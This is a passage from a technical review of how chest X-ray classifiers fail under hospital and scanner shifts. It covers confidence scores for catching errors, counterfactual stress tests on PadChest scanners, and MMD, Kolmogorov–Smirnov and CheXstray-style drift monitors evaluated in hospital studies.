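With the maximum softmax probability, an average of 23.1% of accepted predictions were wrong at the new hospital, about 1.5 times the rate without a shift. The increase was larger than for damaged images, although the average for damaged images includes both mild and severe damage. Monte Carlo dropout did best at the new hospital, but it lowered the average error rate (the AURC) by only one percentage point, while the change of hospital had raised it by nearly eight.

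Deep Gamblers with Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest (best) AURC on images from the training hospitals but the second highest at the new hospital, so a developer who chose a score using only the training hospitals' images would have chosen badly. Most of the other differences are small, and a difference of half a point is weak evidence that one score is better than another.

### More errors or worse ranking?

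If a score ranks errors at random, its AURC equals the error rate on average. So unless the softmax score ranked errors worse than chance, at least 23.1% of all predictions at the new hospital were wrong. The AURC doesn't show how much of its rise came from extra errors or from worse ranking, and in a simple model either could explain all of it.

Suppose the share of errors a hospital accepts is always the cube of the share of correct predictions it accepts. A cut-off that lets through half of the correct predictions then lets through an eighth of the errors, and the failure-detection AUROC is 0.75. If 32% of predictions are wrong, the AURC is about 15%. It rises to about 23% if the share of wrong predictions grows to 43% and the ranking stays equally good, or if the share stays at 32% and the failure-detection AUROC falls to about 0.6. In the first case, the hospital gets many more silent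 failures even though the confidence score works as well as before.

The maximum softmax probability and the entropy are computed from the same predictions, so the difference between 23.1 and 23.6 in the table comes only from how they rank those predictions. Monte Carlo dropout averages several runs, which can change the predictions, so its small advantage may come partly from more accurate diagnoses.

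Labels also complicate the comparison, because some "errors" on NIH images are probably disagreements between the text-mining tools that produced the labels. If the classifier is confident and correct but marked wrong because of a bad label, no score computed from the image can be expected to flag it. This problem should matter less when CheXpert is the new hospital, because CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share a labelling tool.

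The 23.1 is an average over those two moves, and the results for each may differ. Bungert and colleagues found several cases in which a score behaved in opposite ways under two versions of the same shift. On skin photographs, DeVries and Taylor's method beat all the others when the new images came from a New York hospital, but did poorly when they came from Barcelona. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout made the results worse at every level of darkening but better for brightened images. A hospital therefore can't assume that a score that worked after one move will work after another.

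To look for causes, Bungert and colleagues built a tool that plots images by the classifier's features and picks out the most confident errors. In the skin photographs, some malignant growths from the new hospital were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. In the plot, they were well inside the cluster of benign growths, and the classifier confidently called them benign. The plots also showed that the new hospital's chest X-rays were blurrier, but the researchers could not link the blur to particular diseases without a clinical expert.

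Blur is a plausible cause. Halimi et al. (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-Ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, measured how each X-ray's signal is divided between coarse patterns and fine detail. When they grouped images by this profile, the classifier's errors were strongly concentrated in certain groups. The grouping doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital could in principle use it to find images on which the classifier deserves less trust, even when its confidence is high.

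### Errors at the training hospital

Confidence scores miss many errors even without a shift in the data. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six medical datasets without deliberately introducing a shift. One dataset had 26,684 chest X-rays with expert annotations of possible pneumonia, which they divided at random into training, validation and test images. Unlike Bungert and colleagues, they included deep ensembles, each with three networks.

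They used the failure-detection AUROC rather than risk-coverage curves because an ensemble usually diagnoses better than one network, which lowers its risk-coverage curve even if its confidence scores are no better at detecting errors. No score consistently beat the softmax across the datasets, and this held when they repeated the comparison of the less computationally demanding scores and the ensembles with two other network designs. The ensembles slightly raised the diagnostic AUROC on the chest X-rays, from 0.871 to 0.877, but did not consistently improve error detection across the six datasets.

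Bernhardt and colleagues also tested TrustScore, which uses distances between features. It divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class, so a low ratio means the prediction is less certain. TrustScore did significantly worse than the softmax on the chest X-rays but did well on several other datasets. In plots of the features, the classes overlapped more where TrustScore failed. If images of healthy and diseased lungs have similar features, the nearest training images give little information about which diagnosis is right.

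The failure-detection AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but a score at that level can still miss many errors. Suppose a department takes 200 chest X-rays a day, the classifier gets 40 of them wrong, and staff are willing to review a fifth of the correct predictions. Under the cube rule above, about 51% of the errors would go undetected, or 20 a day. If the classifier made 60 errors a day at a new hospital and the confidence score separated errors from correct predictions equally well, about 31 would go undetected.

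Rescaling a classifier's confidence scores does not help catch its errors. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two classifiers with identical predictions, one well calibrated and the other always at least 90% confident. Both had the same failure-detection AUROC, 0.82, because they ranked the cases in the same order of confidence. A developer can therefore correct an overconfident classifier's percentages without catching any more errors, as long as the share of cases sent for review stays the same.

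Few studies have tested whether deep ensembles or feature distances catch more errors than the softmax at a new hospital. The results without a shift give little reason to expect a large gain from ensembles, but there could still be one, because networks that agree on familiar X-rays may disagree on those from elsewhere.

### Unseen diseases at a familiar hospital

A recent test resembles the missing comparison. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) trained a network to sort chest X-rays into pneumonia, COVID-19 and healthy. The network draws its weights at random from learned distributions, and the researchers averaged 80 runs per image. They then scored 8,500 images from ChestX-ray14, which they treated as a "near" shift.

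| Score | AUROC for shift detection |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.711 |
| Their recalibrated uncertainty | 0.745 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.612 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.640 |
| Best of the feature-based methods | 0.650 |

The 8,500 "near" images showed diseases that were not classes in training: pneumothorax, emphysema, fibrosis, a nodule or mass, or atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). These images all came from ChestX-ray14, whereas the training images came from several collections. The source was still familiar to the classifier, because every healthy image in the training data also came from ChestX-ray14.

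This may even have made the task harder. The pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the COVID-19 images from other collections, so the network could learn to associate the look of NIH images with healthy patients. An NIH image of a nodule would then look like a familiar healthy one. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of the source. The AUROCs are therefore evidence about detecting new diseases, but they can't show how well any of these scores would detect images from a new hospital.

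### One hospital's ordinary X-rays against another's

A direct test would score ordinary X-rays from two hospitals with a detector built at the first, then report how well the scores separate the two hospitals' images. Few such tests exist. Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021) noted in *MedShift* that researchers had done little work on detecting differences between medical datasets, and this is still largely true for single chest X-rays.

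Their own method compares X-rays from Emory University with those in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the steps:

1. Divide the Emory images by disease and train an anomaly detector on each class. The detectors are variational autoencoders.
2. Run each detector on the external images of the same class to get an anomaly score for every image.
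3. Sort the external images into groups by their scores.
4. Train a diagnostic classifier on the Emory images, and test it on the external images with and without the most anomalous groups.

The classifier became more accurate on the external images after Guo and colleagues removed the anomalous ones. This is some of the better evidence that an unusual image from another hospital is also more likely to get a wrong diagnosis. But the groups with high scores differed mainly in positioning, noise and image quality, and Emory presumably takes some badly positioned X-rays too. The method also requires the disease class of each external image, which a hospital that has just installed a classifier doesn't have. Guo and colleagues designed it for selecting data, and the survey gives no AUROC for separating the hospitals.

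The detector that Zamzmi and colleagues trained on NIH images comes closer to a direct test. It flagged 85.2% of PadChest images and 17.4% of NIH images, which implies a shift-detection AUROC of at least 0.84 if its ROC curve has the usual bowed shape. So a feature-distance score can separate two hospital datasets fairly well, even image by image. The figures don't show whether the flagged PadChest images were the ones the classifier got wrong.

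Some researchers don't want a detector to react to a new source. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a detector trained on all 112,120 ChestX-ray14 images and tested on X-rays from MIDRC, a US imaging repository. A thousand ordinary MIDRC images served as the normal group, and the anomalies were images with, for example, inverted greys, a missing lung or the head pointing the wrong way. An alarm about the new source counts as a false alarm in this design, but it might be useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its classifier still works.

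### Recognising the dataset instead of the hospital

A high AUROC for telling two public datasets apart would need careful interpretation, because the files differ in ways that have little to do with scanners or patients. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* mentions that the Boston team used different contrast settings from the NIH team and had to remove patient details written into the pixels. If the removal left blank patches, a detector could respond to them. It could also respond to the side markers that Zech and colleagues noticed.

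Rafferty and Rajan used only PA views, which removes just one such clue. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) removes more by reducing images from the four datasets to crops, outlines, or the lungs and heart alone. If a detector can still tell two hospitals apart on these images, text in the corners can't be the reason, but contrast and resolution may be.

Some of these clues would disappear in clinical use, because a vendor would normally prepare images the same way at every hospital and nobody would need to remove patient details before running the classifier. A detector that separates ChestX-ray14 from PadChest by their file processing could therefore miss a real move between the two hospitals. But if a classifier was trained on processed public files and then receives images straight from a scanner, the change in processing is part of the shift and may affect the diagnosis.

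Even a real change in the features may have no effect on the diagnosis. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed this with two DenseNet-121 classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. The last layer of each computes the outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 features, so some combined changes in the features cancel out exactly. They added changes of this kind to the features of 2,000 NIH images, which left every output, and therefore every diagnosis, the same. They then used a statistical test on a compressed version of the features to compare groups of 200 images with and without the changes. The test detected a difference in all six trials.

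## Does a change of scanner alone do harm, and is it noticed?

PadChest lets researchers study the effect of a scanner change mostly separately from other differences between hospitals. All of its images come from one hospital, which used machines from two makers, Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company (IDC), and images from both went through the same labelling process.

The separation isn't perfect. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that PadChest records only the maker, although image processing may differ between devices from the same maker. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that some IDC images have text printed on them, while the Philips images have none. The hospital also didn't assign patients to machines at random, so sicker patients may have been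 scanned more often on one make than the other.

### Trained on one make, tested on the other

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on adult PA views from one of two scanner makers and tested them on images from the other. They trained a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer several times each. They matched the test images for age and the share with pneumonia.

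They measured accuracy by average precision. To compute it, rank the images from the highest score to the lowest, and at each image with pneumonia note what share of the images so far have pneumonia. The average of those shares over all $P$ pneumonia images is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=1} \frac{\text{pneumonia images among the top } i}{i}$$

If two images have pneumonia and they rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the disease frequency, about 0.04 in PadChest, so average precision rises when pneumonia becomes more common, even if the classifier is no better. Without the matching, a difference in pneumonia rates could have looked like an effect of the scanner.

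The classifiers trained on IDC images did substantially worse on Philips images, but those trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on Philips images.

A change of scanner can do harm, but the classifier's unfamiliarity with the new scanner may not be the whole reason. Suppose Philips images are harder to classify, so that every classifier scores 0.30 on IDC images and 0.25 on Philips images, whichever make it was trained on. The IDC classifier then loses 0.05 when it moves to Philips images, and the Philips classifier gains 0.05 when it moves to IDC images. The directions of the published changes fit this explanation, and if it is right, retraining on Philips images would not recover the loss.

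### The same patient on a simulated scanner

The real test images from the two makers show different people. To change the scanner and keep the patient, Stammel and colleagues trained a generative network on PadChest that treats an image $x$ as the product of the scanner $s$, the patient's sex $a$ and a remainder $u$, which holds everything else about the image, including the anatomy:

$$x = g(s, a, u)$$

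The network computes $u$ from a real IDC image, replaces "IDC" with "Philips" and rebuilds the image with $u$ and $a$ unchanged. The result, called a counterfactual, estimates how this patient's X-ray would have looked on the other machine. In the 2024 study, Roschewitz and colleagues tested a similar generator using a network trained to recognise the maker, which assigned 95% of the PadChest counterfactuals to the intended maker. The generator also removed the printed text when it turned an IDC image into a Philips one.

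Stammel and colleagues then ran each classifier on the counterfactuals and compared the simulated change in average precision with the real one. For comparison, they also altered the original images in five ways that developers commonly use to test a classifier's robustness: gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

Over 18 comparisons, the changes simulated with counterfactuals had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. Among the ordinary alterations, sharpening had the highest correlation, at 0.30, and some had negative correlations. On Philips images, the ordinary alterations consistently underestimated the drop in average precision, by a mean of 0.041 to 0.045, which suggests that the real drop was at least 0.04. The counterfactuals were off by 0.017.

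The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds. Accuracy mostly fell in the nine moves to Philips and mostly rose in the nine moves to IDC, so a simulation that got only these two directions right could have a high correlation. Kendall's τ helps to check this. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 18 comparisons form 153 pairs, of which 81 compare a move to Philips with a move to IDC. If the simulation ordered all of those correctly and the other 72 at random, τ would be about 0.53, slightly above the reported 0.49.

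The experiment is therefore good evidence that the simulation can predict which scanner changes will do harm, but only weak evidence that it can predict which network will be harmed most. Stammel and colleagues say that the simulation captures the ranking of models too. On IDC images, it estimated the size of the change no better than simple blurring did, with an average error of 0.032 against 0.031.

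The method did better when scanner and sex changed together, for example from men X-rayed on Philips machines to women X-rayed on IDC ones. The correlation was 0.95 and τ was 0.83, and the counterfactuals had the smallest error in all four combinations.

In the simulation, accuracy fell when only the scanner changed, so differences between the two groups of test patients can't explain the whole loss. But the generator learned the "Philips" look from X-rays of real Philips patients. If they were heavier than the IDC patients, it might make patients look heavier as well as changing the image texture. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the causes of an image's appearance are known, which may not be true in practice.

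### Two studies disagree about the harder scanner

The 2024 study by Roschewitz and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. Their networks were trained on images from both makes, but one of the standard networks detected pneumonia substantially less well on IDC images than on Philips images. They measured diagnostic AUROC instead of average precision and don't mention matching the patients, which might explain the reversal. They also describe IDC as the make with fewer training images, but in the group's work on shift detection it accounts for about 60% of PadChest, so the names may be swapped in one of the papers.

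Both studies support the view that an image's appearance matters. In the 2024 study, the researchers paired each real image with a counterfactual version, made to look as if it came from the other scanner, and trained the network to extract the same features from both. This greatly narrowed the gap between the two makes of scanner. But it is still unclear, even at this one hospital, which scanner is harder for a pneumonia classifier.

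### Changing the mix of scanners

In their study of shift detection, revised in 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether a hospital could notice a change of scanner without knowing any of the new diagnoses. Their 2,000 reference images had PadChest's usual mix of scanners, with 42% of the images from Philips machines. They then drew batches of 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 other images, with a Philips share of 25% or 75%, and used statistical tests to compare each batch with the reference images. They repeated every setting 200 times and counted how often the tests raised an alarm.

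The **output-based test** compares the probabilities that a pneumonia classifier gives to the two groups of images. For every possible cut-off $t$, it computes the share of images that score at or below $t$ in each group, and it takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{ref}}(t) - F_{\text{batch}}(t) \right|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of reference images that score below a given value with the share of the batch that does. $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares at any value. If 80% of the reference images and 70% of the batch score below 0.1, and the gap is smaller at every other score, $D$ is 0.10. The test raises an alarm if $D$ is larger than chance would explain.

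The **feature-based test** compares the images' features, which the researchers first compress to 32 numbers per image. A formula turns the distance between any two images into a similarity $k$ between 0 and 1, and the test computes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \overline{k}_{\text{batch,batch}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{ref,batch}}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of different images. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two images from the same group have an average similarity of 0.6 and two from different groups also have 0.6, the result is 0. If images from different groups have only 0.5, it is 0.2. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the test shuffles the images between the two groups many times and recomputes it.

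Roschewitz and colleagues report these detection rates for PadChest batches of 1,000 images, using features from a network trained without labels on everyday photographs.

| Change in the batch | Output-based test | Feature-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Philips share from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of women from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |

The output-based test caught three in four changes of scanner mix. However, it flagged changes in the mix of male and female patients no more often than it raised false alarms on unchanged batches, which was about 5% of the time.

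The 75% suggests that the scanner has a large effect on the classifier's outputs. Lowering the Philips share from 42% to 25% changes the make for only 17% of the batch, so $D$ is about 17% of the gap between a pure Philips group and a pure IDC group. With 2,000 reference images and 1,000 new ones, an alarm requires a $D$ of about 0.05. The share of images scoring below some cut-off must therefore differ by roughly 0.3 between the two makes, for example 80% for one and 50% for the other. Some of this difference could reflect real differences between the patients.

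By the same arithmetic, replacing every scanner should be much easier to notice. If a hospital with only IDC machines switched to only Philips machines, $D$ would be about 0.3, while about 0.14 is enough to trigger an alarm with a batch of 100 images.

But these classifiers had been trained on X-rays from both makes of scanner, whereas Stammel and colleagues measured the harm to classifiers trained on only one. So the two results don't show whether the tests would catch the changes that lowered accuracy.

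### Why an encoder trained without diagnoses sees more

The feature-based test can use any encoder (a network that turns images into features), including the pneumonia classifier itself. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the test detected changes in scanner and sex ratio substantially more often with encoders trained without labels than with the classifier. On NIH images that radiologists had relabelled for pneumonia, the test often missed even a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% when it used the classifier's features. With the label-free encoders, it detected an average of 85% of the changes in sex ratio in batches of 250 images, and all of them in batches of 1,000.

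This happens because each network only has to keep the information its task requires. A pneumonia classifier needs whatever helps it separate pneumonia from no pneumonia, and it can discard the rest. If the texture of a Philips image doesn't help with the diagnosis, the last layer may barely represent it.

The label-free encoders were trained with SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its contrast, and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. The network must therefore keep whatever distinguishes one image from another, which in chest X-rays includes signs of disease, the patient's build and sex, and the look the scanner gives the image.

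The alterations also teach the network to ignore changes in contrast, but probably not to ignore a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues argue in their 2024 study that real differences between devices and their software are too complex for such simple alterations to reproduce, so much of the scanner's look would survive in the features. Their own remedy, pairing each image with its counterfactual, teaches the network to ignore the scanner. This improves the diagnosis but should make the features worse for detecting a new machine, so a hospital may want separate networks for diagnosis and monitoring.

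More surprisingly, the encoder trained on everyday photographs did as well as the one trained on X-rays, and sometimes better. Such encoders are freely available, so a hospital wouldn't have to train one. But the label-free encoders differed in which changes they detected. A reviewer of the conference version asked whether some changes might not affect these encoders' features at all, and good results at detecting changes in scanner and sex can't rule that out.

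### A new scanner or more pneumonia?

Because a new scanner and a rise in pneumonia can affect the outputs in similar ways, Roschewitz and colleagues combine the two tests to tell them apart:

1. Run both tests, and stop if neither finds a difference.
2. Estimate from the classifier's outputs how common pneumonia is in the new batch.
3. Resample the reference images, whose diagnoses are known, so that pneumonia is equally common among them.
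4. Repeat the feature-based test. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
5. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output-based test. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, conclude that prevalence has changed too.

With batches of 500, the procedure correctly identified more than 80% of the scanner changes, whether the Philips share had fallen to 25% or risen to 75%. When the scanner mix and the pneumonia rate changed together, it was right for 77% of PadChest batches of 1,000. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both change the images.

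The procedure's second step is its weak point because the estimate assumes that only prevalence has changed. If a new scanner raises the classifier's outputs while pneumonia prevalence stays at 4%, the procedure may estimate 10% and resample the reference images to match. The outputs for the reference and new images then agree, so the procedure wrongly reports a rise in pneumonia in addition to the change in the images.

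Acting on such an estimate can help or do harm, depending on what has changed. The researchers raised the pneumonia rate in PadChest test images from 3% to 20%, and a standard correction for prevalence restored the match between the classifier's probabilities and the true frequencies. When they instead raised the share of images from Philips scanners to 90%, the match got worse, and the same correction worsened it much further.

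### An alarm about a batch

Both tests use a whole batch because pooling many images reveals differences too small to see in one. An alarm doesn't identify which of the 1,000 X-rays are affected or which diagnoses to recheck. In these experiments, no individual X-ray is unusual, because the reference images include both makes of scanner. A batch that is 75% Philips differs from one that is 42% Philips only in the proportion of images from each make.

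Batch size also determines how long staff wait for a result and how often they investigate false alarms. At 200 chest X-rays a day, a batch of 1,000 takes five days to collect, and a 5% false alarm rate per batch means about one false alarm every 100 days. Batches of 100 give a result twice a day but a false alarm about every ten days. They also miss more subtle changes.

A hospital can detect a new machine by reading the maker's name in the image file, which also shows which X-rays came from that machine. The tests are more useful for changes the file may not record, such as a software update that alters the processing on an existing scanner.

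## Does the alarm come before accuracy falls?

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the classifier starts making more mistakes. Checking this requires tracking accuracy over the same weeks as the alarms, which few researchers have done. The best real-world evidence comes from two hospital systems during the first wave of COVID-19. At one, the alarm came while average accuracy stayed about the same, and at the other, accuracy began to change about three weeks before the alarm.

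### Four possible outcomes

| | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm with harm | Alarm without harm |
| No alarm | Harm without alarm | Neither |

An alarm can waste staff time if the images have changed but accuracy has not fallen. A missed fall in accuracy is more dangerous, and a detector that uses only images cannot catch one caused solely by a change in how the diagnoses relate to the images. In experiments on artificial data in *What Changed?* (2026), one such detector found a change in the inputs within 1,000 samples but missed every change in the relation between inputs and labels.

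Monitors can also miss harmful changes in the inputs. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation outside medical imaging in which precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable signal from any monitor.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tried to build a test that responds mainly to harmful changes. They train several networks to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data. If the new images closely resemble the old ones, the networks can hardly do both, so strong disagreement suggests that the training data don't determine how to classify the new images. But they define a harmful shift as one that "may weaken" a model's performance, so an alarm indicates only a risk of harm.

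### What counts as early?

Suppose a hospital phases in a new scanner. The first images arrive on day 0, and the alarm comes on day 10. Accuracy drops below the hospital's limit on day 25, and the hospital learns of the drop from confirmed diagnoses on day 55. The alarm's lead time is 15 days before the drop and 45 days before the diagnoses show it.

A positive lead time is possible only if the harm builds up gradually. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates a gradual change and a sudden one. In the gradual change, a second scanner takes a growing share of the examinations until it handles half of them. In the sudden one, the manufacturer's update to the image processing makes images sharper, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity shift at once. A monitor that needs the new images to detect a change cannot warn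 of the sudden one in advance. The same is true when a classifier moves to another hospital, because the first patient there is already affected.

An alarm that comes after accuracy falls can still come sooner than one that depends on true labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested a monitor that tracks precision using true labels, with 300 cases a day. When the labels arrived immediately, it raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. When they took a week, the alarm came several days later. When they took a month, it raised no alarm during the simulation, which covered about 33 days.

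A convincing test of early warning would have these steps:

1. Fix the classifier, the alarm threshold and the drop in accuracy that counts as harm.
2. Run the monitor through a stable period with known diagnoses, to count false alarms and measure how much accuracy varies by chance.
3. Record the date of the change and of every alarm after it.
4. Collect the diagnoses for the same images and find the date on which accuracy crossed the limit.
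5. Repeat this for many changes, including harmless ones.

Without the second and last steps, a useless monitor can appear to predict drops in accuracy. A monitor that raises false alarms at random, on average once every ten days, has a 95% chance of raising at least one in the 30 days before any given drop.

Small changes also take longer to detect. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports simulated monitoring with four sizes of shift. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector took an average of 7.4 days to flag the smallest shift and 2.0 for the largest. A detector based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the feature test from the scanner experiments, flagged none of the shifts.

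### COVID-19 in a Canadian hospital system

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest radiographs taken from 2016 to 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier, a DenseNet-121, was trained on MIMIC-CXR and then on 10,000 local images from before the pandemic. COVID-19 led to many X-rays with hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, while fewer patients came in with other diseases.

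The researchers built three monitors that work without diagnoses. One compares images using 512 features from an autoencoder, one compares the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combines the two. All three use an MMD test and raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05. To track changes during the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them.

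The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. The classifier's diagnostic AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed fairly stable throughout, so by that measure accuracy did not fall before or after the alarms.

Averaging may have hidden a drop in accuracy on some findings, though. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the F1 scores of individual findings moved more. AUROC also doesn't depend on the cut-off for calling a finding present, so it can stay steady while errors at that cut-off increase. The "true" diagnoses were extracted from radiologists' reports by the CheXpert labeller, so a change in how radiologists wrote during the pandemic could have affected the measured accuracy.

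The reference period in this design moves forward with time. About three months after a lasting change begins, both groups contain only images taken after it, and the monitor can stop raising alarms even though the classifier is still receiving images unlike its training data. To check whether its images still resemble the training data, a hospital needs a fixed reference.

### How many images does an alarm need?

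Kore and colleagues also altered the mix of patients, replacing between 5% and 50% of a random sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined monitor detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected replacement with patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. This may be partly because the groups started with different shares. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so a 5% replacement raises their share to almost 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so even a 30% replacement raises their share only to 73%. Kore and colleagues considered rarity as an explanation but found that it failed for inpatients, who were easier to detect than outpatients despite being more common.

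The monitor needed large samples to detect a change in the sex ratio. When the researchers replaced some of the patients with men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500. With samples of 4,000 it fell below 0.05, but only when they replaced 40% of the patients, which would raise the share of men from, say, 50% to 70%. A department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day needs 20 days to collect 4,000. The monitor detected COVID-19 with samples of 500, so the pandemic must have changed the images and outputs far more than a shift in the sex ratio does.

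The combined monitor was usually more sensitive than the image monitor, but only slightly more sensitive than the output monitor. In the PadChest scanner experiments, by contrast, features revealed a change in the sex ratio far better than outputs did. The two teams used different encoders, and an autoencoder trained to rebuild images may represent patient differences less clearly than an encoder trained to tell images apart.

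### CheXstray and its successor

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, built a single score meant to follow accuracy. It compares the last 30 days with a reference period on many measurements, including the information in the image files, the features from an autoencoder and the classifier's outputs. If $m_i$ is the test statistic for measurement $i$, the score is

$$\text{MMC} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{m_i - \zeta_i}{\eta_i}$$

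where $\zeta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the statistic's usual mean and standard deviation. The weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for measurements that correlated with AUROC in earlier data. The researchers set the signs so that the score drops as the new images become less similar to the old ones.

In one experiment, PadChest images from 2014 were fed through the system in date order, and the mix of images was deliberately changed. Adding side views lowered AUROC from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the score to about −4. Removing the frontal views as well lowered AUROC to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. The score also fell when the images were switched to cases that were hard for the classifier.

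The score tracked accuracy, partly because the team fitted its weights on data with added hard cases and then tested it on hard cases. With equal weights, the curves for different levels of difficulty lay close together. The score was less reliable as a measure of how far accuracy had fallen. When the team added children's X-rays, the score fell much more sharply than the AUROC for pneumonia. Every disturbance changed the images and the accuracy on the same day, so the experiments could not show an alarm coming before accuracy fell.

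In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a revised score, MMC+, on real events. They used all 90,581 adult chest X-ray studies they could retrieve from Massachusetts General Hospital for July 2019 to June 2021. They trained the classifier on the first three months and used the next three as the reference. MMC+ rises as images become less like the reference images. The team set the alarm threshold at 10 using a formula that limits the probability of a false alarm to 1% per window, and they used no examples of drift to set it.

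MMC+ and the changes in AUROC for nearly all findings began to rise rapidly in mid-March 2020. But MMC+ stayed below the alarm threshold for 27 daily windows after Massachusetts declared an emergency on March 10, so the first alarm came around April 6. Much of the delay is due to the 30-day window, because three days after a sudden change, only about a tenth of its images were taken after the change. A shorter window reacts faster but gives a noisier score.

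The alarm then stayed on until the data ended, 15 months later. Accuracy for "pleural other", a group of less common findings in the lining of the lung, rose at first and then dipped around June 2020. That dip came after the alarm started, but so would any dip in those 15 months. The table shows how often AUROC stayed within its usual range (three standard deviations either side of its average in the reference period).

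| Finding | Below the alarm threshold | Above it | Change in AUROC after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71% | 5% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Rose from May |
| Atelectasis | 91% | 39% | Rose slightly |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 89% | Moved in both directions |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% | Varied widely, as before |

During the same alarm, performance fell for cardiomegaly and rose for lung opacity. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of changes in performance, and they recommend an audit when one occurs. For cardiomegaly, a more direct clue was in the image files, where the share of AP views, which make the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%.

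The team also checked the Boston images with an MMD test like Kore and colleagues'. Its p-value often fell below 0.05 when nothing substantial had changed. With many images, a test can detect real differences that are too small to matter, so larger samples make a monitor more sensitive but can also cause more alarms for harmless changes.

### A change in the features that cannot affect the diagnosis

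COVID-19 changed the patients, the views and the diseases at once, so neither hospital study can show which part of the change caused an alarm. In a more controlled test, Badea and colleagues ran their CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR classifiers on NIH images altered in ten ways: brightness, contrast, gamma, noise, blur, rotation, lower resolution, a blocked centre, darkened edges, and a mixture. Each alteration had three strengths, giving 30 conditions for each classifier.

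For each condition, an MMD test compared 200 unaltered reference images with 200 altered images from other examinations. The feature monitor used the classifier's 1,024 features, compressed to 64 numbers, and the output monitor used the logits for five findings. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Few of these alarms were due to chance, since each monitor raised only one or two false alarms in 30 trials per classifier on unaltered images.

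The feature monitor may look like the better one, but it also reacts to the changes described earlier that cancel out in the network's last layer. That layer turns the features $h$ into logits $z$ with a table of weights $W$ and constants $b$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

Suppose the features change by $\delta$, and $W\delta = 0$. Then

$$W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + W\delta + b = Wh + b$$

The logits, probabilities and diagnoses don't change. For example, if one output is $z = 2h_1 - h_2$, features of (3, 1) give a logit of 5. Adding $\delta = (1, 2)$ changes the features to (4, 3), and the logit is still 5.

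The changes that satisfy $W\delta = 0$ form the null space of $W$, which is large in these classifiers. Each classifier has 18 output slots, but seven are effectively inactive, and the other 11 impose only 11 independent constraints on the features. The features can therefore change in 1,013 of their 1,024 dimensions without affecting the outputs.

To make such a change, Badea and colleagues took the direction $v$ in which the reference features vary most and removed the part that affects the outputs:

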